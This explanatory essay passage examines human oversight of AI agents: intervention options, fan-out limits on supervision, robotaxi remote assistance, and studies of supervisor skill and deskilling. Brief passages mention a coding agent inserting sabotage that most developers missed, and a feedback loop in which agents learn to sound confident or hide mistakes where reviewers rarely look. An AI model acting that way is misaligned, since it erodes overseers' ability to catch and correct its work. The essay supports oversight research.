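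OpenAI could shorten the chain by having a monitor, rather than a person, send the instruction to stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company moved in this direction in August, with a rule to halt a process unless somebody confirmed within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under such a rule, a run stops even if the reviewer hesitates or is absent. The result then depends on how good the monitor is, and in September OpenAI found that its monitor had underrated the severity of some similar cases. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

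### Stopping, correcting, redirecting and undoing

Even a timely intervention can fail if it is the wrong kind. During the courier's outage, the supervisor could stop the agent, correct individual refunds, give it new instructions or take back the money.

Stopping an agent is a good first move because it prevents further harm and requires the least understanding. It does nothing about refunds already paid, and it can leave work half finished. If the stop comes after the agent pays a refund but before it marks the case as closed, the next run may pay the refund again. The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second payment with the same case number. Stopping an agent halfway through converting a customer database could be worse, because both the old software and the new may be unable to read the result. Programmers avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take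 effect together or not at all. A transaction cannot cover an email or a bank payment, because the database cannot undo either once it has been sent.

In a laboratory, a sudden stop can itself be dangerous. An agent that has started to heat a mixture may need to cool it before anyone switches the equipment off. Designers have to decide beforehand what a safe stop is, because a supervisor with only seconds to act will not be able to work it out.

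Correcting means repairing a particular result while the agent continues. It suits isolated mistakes, such as one refund for the wrong amount. In the outage, the supervisor would correct refunds one at a time while the agent made ten more every minute. The agent might also undo a correction, for instance by reopening a case the supervisor had closed.

The supervisor can redirect the agent by changing its instructions, perhaps telling it to ignore this courier's tracking data until noon. This deals with the cause and lets the agent carry on with other requests. But it works only if the agent understands the new instruction and applies it consistently, and developers report that correcting a coding agent midway often fails. It is safer to have the payment system block refunds for that courier's parcels, because the agent cannot misinterpret a block.

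Undoing an agent's changes works well for code, because developers keep earlier versions and can return to one with a single command. It is harder in live systems, because other people keep using them. If the shop restored last night's copy of its order database, it would remove the agent's mistakes along with every order customers placed since. The supervisor would instead have to reverse the 110 refunds individually, and some customers might already have spent the money.

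Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, it can apologise, but the recipient still has the address. Zhu and Cai observe that developers have demonstrated agents' growing range of actions more convincingly than their ability to recover from errors. Researchers often evaluate agents in environments that can be reset, so a good score there is little evidence that an agent can clean up after a mistake in a live business.

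A supervisor can stop an irreversible action only before the agent takes it, so the shop can require approval for such actions or delay them. For example, holding every outgoing email for ten minutes would let the supervisor cancel those the agent wrote just before an alert. But if the response took 11 minutes, the earliest of those emails would already have gone out.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that regulators, too, lack suitable tools for intervening in what agents do. A shop can test its own button with a drill. It could feed false tracking data to a copy of the agent that pays no real money, without telling anyone on duty, and measure how long each step of the response takes. It should run the drill on a Sunday night as well as a Tuesday morning. If the Sunday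 drill takes 40 minutes instead of 11, the shop should plan for 400 bad refunds or make the agent slower when fewer people are watching.

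## How many agents one person can supervise

The 11-minute response time for the courier's outage is based on the supervisor having only one agent to watch. If the same person also supervises agents that answer complaints, order stock and edit the website, an alert from one agent can arrive while they are busy with another.

A person can supervise only as many agents as they can run while still noticing a problem in any of them and dealing with it in time. They can usually leave many more running, because that depends mainly on money and computing power. A developer who starts twenty coding agents and goes home is not supervising any of them if nobody would discover a bad run before it reached customers.

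### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), calculate it from two times. The neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how much attention it then needs from a person:

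fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a developer's attention. While it works, the developer can help four other agents for 5 minutes each, so one developer can supervise five agents in total (20/5 + 1).

This assumes that the developer can start helping immediately. If they first need 3 minutes to remember what the agent was doing and why, each interaction takes 8 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.5 (20/8 + 1), which in practice means three agents. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They also expected regaining context to take longer as the number of robots grew, so adding an agent can make all the others slower to supervise.

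Greater autonomy raises the fan-out only if the agents don't need much more of the supervisor's attention. A developer can supervise three agents (a fan-out of three) if each can work alone for an hour but needs instructions that take half an hour to write. The same developer could supervise more agents if they were less independent but each needed only 5 minutes of attention every 20 minutes.

The formula is harder to apply to AI agents than to simple robots. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and appear to be making good progress. If a developer measured neglect time by how long the agent runs before asking for help, an agent that never asked would have an infinite fan-out.

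Olsen and Goodrich encountered a version of this problem. A robot could be getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end, and people often stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong. For a coding agent, the neglect time should therefore end when an unnoticed mistake could become serious, which may be long before the agent asks a question. The interaction time should also include reviewing the work. If 20 minutes of an agent's output takes 20 minutes to review properly, one person can supervise two agents.

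### Waiting and lost awareness

The original formula assumes that a person attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help (a loss of situation awareness). If each coding agent in the example waits an average of 4 minutes, the fan-out falls from 3.5 to about 2.7 (20/12 + 1), so one person can supervise only two agents.

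Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one easier and one harder. The drones flew themselves, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. The researchers compared four versions of the software, with three people using each.

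Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the participant was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. The researchers recorded the second kind of wait only when the participant was doing nothing else, so they had time to help but didn't know a drone needed help. Giving each person fewer drones might not have prevented such lapses, because people can also lose awareness when they are bored.

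Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and many requests for help piled up late in the harder session.

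Each version had three participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The formula also counts waiting as if it used up the supervisor's attention, which is a rough way to penalise delay. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit on how many drones one person could control, not a forecast.

Researchers still use fan-out to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15. The calculation allowed 5 seconds for a pilot to understand the situation before taking manual control, which took about 33 seconds. Five seconds may be enough for someone already watching the fleet, but the calculation does not account for a problem that goes unnoticed for several minutes.

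### When several agents need help at once

The original fan-out of five works only if the agents take turns. Suppose instead that they ask for help at random times, and that the 20 minutes of work and 5 minutes of help are only averages. In a standard queueing model, where both times vary widely, the developer is busy 80% of the time and an agent waits about six minutes each time it needs help. On average, 3.2 agents are working at any moment, compared with 4 if they took turns.

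An average workload below 100% can still be too high. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing model, four agents would keep the developer busy 69% of the time, so a fifth agent would take them past 70%.

Several agents can also ask for help at the same time because they share a problem. If a change to shared code breaks all five agents' work, and each needs its own 5-minute repair, the last one waits 20 minutes for its repair to start. An agent that pauses safely loses only that time, but a refund agent that kept making ten bad payments a minute would make 200 during the wait.

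A light average workload doesn't guarantee a quick response. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while it learned to handle objects such as test tubes. From these measurements, the researchers estimated that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, which gives a fan-out of between 33 and 118. But they caution that these averages don't limit how many robots may need help at once or how long they wait. They suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only those that need help, but tested neither idea with several robots.

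### Forty robotaxis per person

Robotaxi companies operate at similar ratios. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. Its competitor Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had three vehicles per operator.

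Waymo's staff answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously, so these ratios don't mean that one person watches 40 cars. Each car's driving system can accept or reject their advice. Staff may judge whether it is safe to pass an emergency vehicle, or check that the cabin is clean. A typical exchange lasts a few seconds, and the car usually solves the problem before anyone replies, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*.

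The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo's other figures suggest that its staff can spend, on average, less than two minutes on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides in that time.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Markey's report, found that remote staff generally do not control a car's steering, braking or acceleration, but Tesla's staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. Some of Waymo's American staff can make a stopped car move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. Waymo told Congress that its staff had never done this outside training, Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

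Advice can still affect safety. All the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) rejects Waymo's distinction. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the remote person are safe together.

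A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the weakness of relying on an average. Waymo's cars overwhelmed the remote assistance system with requests, and groups of them stood still at intersections, as Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. If a third of Waymo's fleet called at once and each call took a minute, 70 people would need about 14 minutes to answer them all.

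A company that wants one person to supervise 40 office agents should check whether its agents resemble robotaxis. Robotaxis handle the moment-to-moment driving themselves, and most of their questions take seconds to answer. Many of the cars are designed to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. A developer may have to read several files to answer a coding agent's question, and the agent won't ask about a mistake it doesn't detect.

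### Three coding agents at a time

Developers who run several coding agents usually choose much smaller numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents in June, half of them research interns. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. One had given small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

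Most of the developers had started running sessions in parallel to avoid waiting for a single agent to finish. They then had to keep the agents from editing the same files, remember what they had asked each one to do, and notice when one needed them. They often missed questions and errors that needed immediate attention. Some returned to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

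The researchers built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help with these problems. It identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same files, proposes a plan, records each session and alerts the developer when an agent needs attention. In August, they tested it with 16 developers, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small apps, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per app to complete six tickets, or small programming tasks. The researchers varied the order to keep practice from favouring either condition.

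| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success at redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All figures are averages, and the last three rows are the developers' own ratings. Throughput, the number of tickets completed per minute, rose by 63%, and developers used about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported being much better at noticing when agents needed them. The small rises in perceived control and success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant.

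With only 16 people, the test could have missed a modest improvement in control. Even so, the contrast makes sense, because a developer can know that an agent is stuck without knowing how to correct it. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the agents' work easier to check, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

The extra agent is also weak evidence that developers could supervise more, because ParallelPilot's plans include a suggested number of agents and some developers may have followed it.

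### Why throughput is a poor measure

The easiest way to increase throughput is to stop checking the work. Suppose one developer runs six agents and accepts 12 tickets an hour without reading them, while another runs three, reviews everything and accepts six. If a quarter of the agents' changes contain a serious error, the first developer releases three bad changes an hour. The second may release none, but looks half as productive when measured by accepted tickets.

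The ParallelPilot test did not require developers to review code. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code, but did not measure how accurately developers judged those changes. One participant said the tool made them more likely to keep moving and less likely to inspect the work closely or ask follow-up questions. Two others said that without the tool, checking each session had reminded them what the agent was doing.

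Supervisors are at serious risk of accepting agents' work too easily. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

A better test would adapt one of Olsen and Goodrich's methods for measuring fan-out, which is to add robots until performance stops improving. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier simulations in which performance stopped improving at about eight robots, though the number depends heavily on the task. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, describe a further stage in which adding vehicles reduces the total work done.

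Researchers could plant errors in AI agents' work and have the same developers supervise one, three, five and eight agents at a time. They would record how many errors the developers caught and how long each took to correct. If the catch rate fell sharply between three agents and five, three would be a sensible limit for that kind of work, even if developers completed more tickets with eight.

### The strain of switching

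Supervising several agents can also be tiring, though the evidence from coding comes from small groups. Before the test, Long and colleagues surveyed the 16 participants about their usual work. Fourteen found switching between sessions mentally taxing, 11 missed changes in an agent's status, and 10 were unsure when to intervene. In the earlier interviews, one developer said that keeping track of different features left their brain "fried quickly". All these people worked at one company, so such fatigue may be more or less common among workers in general.

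In *From One to Many* (2024), people who interacted with a swarm of robots found the task harder when more of the robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. They also became more emotionally aroused. The study measured how people felt during the task, not their ability to catch errors.

Better tools may reduce some of the strain. With ParallelPilot, developers' average rating of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.50 to 2.69 out of 7. But each test block lasted 20 minutes, too short to measure fatigue over a working day. Long and colleagues acknowledge that such short blocks may also understate how hard it is to recover a session's context after a longer absence.

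Running agents in parallel also removes some of the breaks in a developer's day. One interviewee used to be idle while code compiled, but with five or six agents was nearly always answering their questions or redirecting them. Breaks restored attention in Mackworth's experiments, so a developer who fills every pause with another agent may be able to supervise fewer agents in the late afternoon than in the morning.

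## The skills a supervisor needs, and whether supervising preserves them

Supervisors need to know the work well enough to recognise mistakes. Unlike fatigue, the loss of that knowledge can't be fixed with rest. Researchers disagree about whether supervising agents causes this loss, and the answer depends partly on which skills supervision requires.

Supervisors need skill in the work and skill in supervising. Skill in the work means being able to do the task without the agent. If the agent handles refunds, that includes reading a courier's record, applying the policy and recognising a doctored receipt. Skill in supervising means getting good work from an agent and noticing when the work is bad. A clerk who has handled refunds for ten years may spot a fraud at once but write instructions so vague that the agent has to guess, and a good project manager may write clear instructions but not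 recognise the doctored receipt.

### Seven supervisory skills

Supervision begins with **stating the task and its limits**. The instruction "Refund customers whose parcels did not arrive" leaves the agent to decide how late a parcel must be and whether a courier's outage counts. A skilled supervisor would add that the parcel must be at least ten days late, that the refund can't exceed what the customer paid, and that the money must return to the original account. To test an instruction, the supervisor and a colleague from another department could each apply it to the same twenty old requests. Where their decisions differ, the instruction probably has a gap.

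The supervisor also has to **split the work so that someone can check it**. If the agent investigates a refund claim and pays it in one step, the supervisor sees only a payment of $84. The agent could instead record whether the parcel arrived, then record what the customer paid, and then propose an amount. A program could check the first two steps against the courier's record and the order, and the supervisor could see which step led to a wrong refund.

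A supervisor who can **predict where an agent will fail** knows which work to check. They might expect trouble with gift cards, or with customers who describe two problems in one message. People easily overrate this skill because they remember the failures they saw coming. To test it, the supervisor could look at 100 requests before seeing any results and mark the ten they most expect the agent to get wrong. If the agent fails on ten and the supervisor marked six of those, they did far better than random marking, which would catch one on average.

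Such predictions help the supervisor choose which requests to review. A random sample can be used to estimate the overall failure rate, but if the shop starts accepting a new payment method on Monday, 300 random requests may include only two or three that used it. The supervisor should then review perhaps 30 more requests that used the new method, and exclude them from the estimate of the overall rate.

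Reviewing a trace means **comparing the agent's account with the evidence**, because an agent can describe a check it never made as fluently as one it did. For example, the agent may write that a photograph clearly shows water damage and that the courier has confirmed the problem. A skilled reviewer opens the photograph and the courier's record, and may find that the courier confirmed only that the parcel arrived.

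**Deciding when to stop a run** involves comparing the cost of a mistaken pause with the cost of carrying on. Suppose a ten-minute pause costs the shop $50 in complaints and extra work, while a faulty agent would pay out $3,000 in bad refunds over the same ten minutes. If p is the probability that something is wrong, pausing is worthwhile when:

p × $3,000 > $50

This holds for any p above about 1.7%. A supervisor who waits until they are fairly sure has waited much too long.

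Finally, supervisors have to **notice their own inattention**. Someone who normally spends 10 minutes on a trace but has just finished six in 15 minutes has probably stopped reading properly. Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to recognise such signs, and having software check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. The software is useful because people are worst at judging their own attention when they are inattentive.

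Most of these skills depend on knowing the work. Someone who has never handled a damage claim will struggle to judge the photograph or predict where the agent will go wrong, even if they understand agents well.

### Practising on failures

Psychologists have tested whether people supervise automation better after they have seen it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could also look up tank levels, gas flows and other readings themselves, and had practised finding faults by hand.

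The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. The students who had seen it fail also checked more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

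Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and the gap between the groups had almost disappeared (22% against 18%). The first group had apparently learned from the earlier failure. Training teaches that lesson before a real failure does any damage.

The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the training had used wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

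People therefore seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A refund supervisor who has practised on frauds the agent missed may still trust its explanations as much as before. The supervisor would also need to practise on refunds that the agent flagged or justified for the wrong reason.

Checking more of the evidence helped, though it wasn't always enough. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had earlier looked up 89% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, while those who accepted it had looked up 49%. But a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at everything they needed to reject it.

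The groups of students were small and took the test on the same day as the training, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. The results are compatible with the pessimism about training in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, since training reduced one kind of error and left the other as common as before.

Seeded errors can extend this practice into everyday work. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Seeding also makes bad items less rare, which should help because people often overlook rare ones. But a shop that adds 15 bad refunds to a monthly sample of 300 raises their share to only about 5%, which is still fairly rare.

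Seeding also gives a rough measure of the reviewer's catch rate. If they catch 12 of the 15, their true rate could be between about 52% and 96%, at 95% confidence. After four months at the same rate (48 of 60), the range narrows to between 68% and 89%. The shop should therefore track the rate over several months and vary the errors so that reviewers don't learn to recognise the planted ones. It also has to make sure that no planted refund pays out.

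Some companies already train people by planting errors for them to catch. A December 2026 column in Business Standard described exercises in which loan officers receive a misleading recommendation or personnel managers receive a biased shortlist. They have to find the problem and justify stepping in. The column doesn't report any results from these exercises.

### Bainbridge's argument

Training has to achieve more if the job itself wears the skills away. The classic argument that it does comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants and similar industries. The argument has five premises:

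1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the rest to people.
2. The operator therefore has to watch the automation and take over when it cannot cope.
3. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation.
4. People keep that skill only by using it and seeing the results.
5. Automation removes most of the occasions for using it.

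It follows that better automation leaves operators less prepared for the cases that still need them.

Bainbridge supports the fourth premise with studies of plant operators. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot the target in both directions. An expert who has spent years only watching may also overshoot, and then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often.

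A company installs an automatic system because the system decides faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow each decision in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires knowing what acceptable results look like.

Bainbridge observed that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills they had gained from running the plants by hand. Later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

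The argument applies less strongly to AI agents than to chemical plants. Agents fail on easy cases as well as hard ones. The refund agent that mishandles gift cards makes a mistake that any attentive clerk could correct. Pausing an agent also causes little disruption, so the supervisor can spend an hour looking up a forgotten rule, whereas a plant operator may have minutes. And if the agent often needs help, the supervisor gets plenty of practice, as Bainbridge acknowledged of plants with frequent alarms.

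However, supervising may give people practice in the wrong cases. A supervisor who approves 500 refunds above $200 every month will stay familiar with large refunds but gradually become less familiar with small ones, where a new kind of fraud could start. Experiments are needed to show whether people lose skill this way, and how quickly.

### Colonoscopy without AI after AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse at working without AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how this rate changed in examinations without AI after endoscopists had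 started using AI in others.

The study covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the system was used. In the three months before the change, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

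The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the mix of patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The busier schedule could have made endoscopists less thorough, or the new patients could have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those rates had been partly due to luck.

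The study's detection rate for examinations with AI strengthens the doubt. It was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain the difference. Either the endoscopists had become less attentive even with AI's help, or there was less to find.

If the drop was real, forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the endoscopists had kept up most of their practice. They still performed 648 examinations without AI in three months, about 18% fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI are less motivated and less focused when it is off. This is a different mechanism from the one Bainbridge described, and more practice might not fix it.

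A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

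| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed from its original results by more than chance could explain. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish endoscopists may have done worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect might fade once they stop using it altogether.

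The trial was too small to rule out a loss among the experienced endoscopists. Its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced endoscopists also had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal.

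### Learning to code with AI help

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern skills that people already had, but Bainbridge worried that later generations would never acquire them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial run through a research programme at Anthropic.

Researchers recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills the researchers considered most important for supervising AI-written code. The quiz left out writing code, partly because people can easily look up the exact wording of a command.

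The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points. In its summary, Anthropic gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The difference was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations, and was widest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but this could be due to chance.

Those without AI had also run into more errors, a median of three each compared with one. Shen and Tamkin think this group learned to debug by solving them. This is close to Bainbridge's fourth premise, since the assistant removed difficulties that would have given people practice.

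The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
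| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been stronger programmers.

The study lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. It used a chat assistant, which programmers have to ask for help, whereas an agent can do the whole job while they are elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to affect learning more, but they did not test one.

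Programming students showed a similar pattern in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on their coding tasks, and those without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Someone who can't remember any of their code may find it hard to explain or repair, although recalling a line word for word is not an important skill in itself.

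AI help can also reduce how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost the AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

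That experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment screened everyone with a test beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipped problems could have been due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints.

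People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so this looks like a loss of effort. A supervisor who does badly without AI may never have learned the work, may have forgotten it, or may have stopped trying, and a training course would be a poor remedy for lack of effort.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires critical thinking, awareness of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the work. People who use AI heavily have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or solve problems themselves, so these abilities weaken.

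Most of the evidence concerns people who let AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay or solving a problem, so it doesn't show that supervising in general erodes skills. A supervisor who investigates doubtful refunds all day is still exercising judgement, and may even get better at it, while one who clicks through summaries isn't exercising it. To test the broader claim, researchers could randomly assign supervisors to spend different shares of their time on unaided work, follow them for a year, and measure how many deliberately planted errors each person caught and how well that person did the work alone.

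Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users accept their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, developers may count those approvals as successes and train the agent to produce more work like it.

Suppose the refund agent writes some of its reports confidently and spells out its doubts in others, and 80 of every 100 refunds are correct whichever style it uses. A careful reviewer approves 80 of every 100 reports in each style. A careless one might approve 98 of the confident reports and 85 of the doubtful ones. Training on the careless reviewer's approvals would favour confident reports, although they are no more accurate. The next reviewer would then see fewer expressed doubts and have less reason to look closely.

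This outcome can arise without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer reliably indicates good work. An agent could also come to make its mistakes in places that reviewers seldom inspect. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a potential one and don't measure it in a working agent. A developer could interrupt the loop by checking approvals against independent evidence, such as payment disputes or the reviewer's catch rate on deliberately planted errors, before training on those approvals.

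One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and that researchers are mistaking a transition for a permanent decline. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points show that adapting to agents is harder, but not that people will fail. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, since detection without AI did not measurably suffer in the long run.

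Another objection is that some of the lost skills no longer matter. Anthropic expects remembering a command's exact syntax to become less important than designing a system well. Typing a polite letter quickly will probably become less important for a refund clerk too. A reasonable test is whether a supervisor without the skill would miss errors. Slow typing wouldn't stop a supervisor from recognising a doctored receipt, but never having compared a receipt with an order might.

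A stronger version of this objection is that better-aligned agents, or automated monitors, will make human supervisors unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents serve people with conflicting needs and will keep making mistakes, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the people who supply those preferences. In Anthropic's test, automated monitors caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But Bainbridge's question about alarms also applies to monitors. Somebody has to notice when they stop working, and that person needs to be able to recognise a bad action.

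### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend interface designs that make people think before they approve, and changes to how organisations arrange the work. They don't test any of the organisational changes, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

**Unaided practice** comes most directly from Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The refund supervisor could decide 80 randomly chosen requests a month before seeing the agent's answers. At six minutes each, this would take eight hours, adding about 12% to the sampling plan's 67 hours. It would also check the agent independently, because every disagreement means that either the agent or the supervisor has made a mistake.

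With **rotation**, people alternate between assisted and unassisted work, or between supervising and other tasks. The endoscopists in the Polish study were already alternating between days with and without AI when their detection rate without it fell. If AI caused that fall, rotation alone did not prevent it.

Breaks restore attention, as Mackworth's experiments showed, but they don't restore forgotten skills or teach new ones. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest dividing long or high-stakes work into shifts, so that someone fresh takes over before the first person gets tired.

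**Separate reviewers** are people who don't benefit from approving the work. A manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds has a reason not to check them closely. A second reviewer can also catch what the first one missed. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. They will catch fewer if both start by reading the same persuasive summary. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

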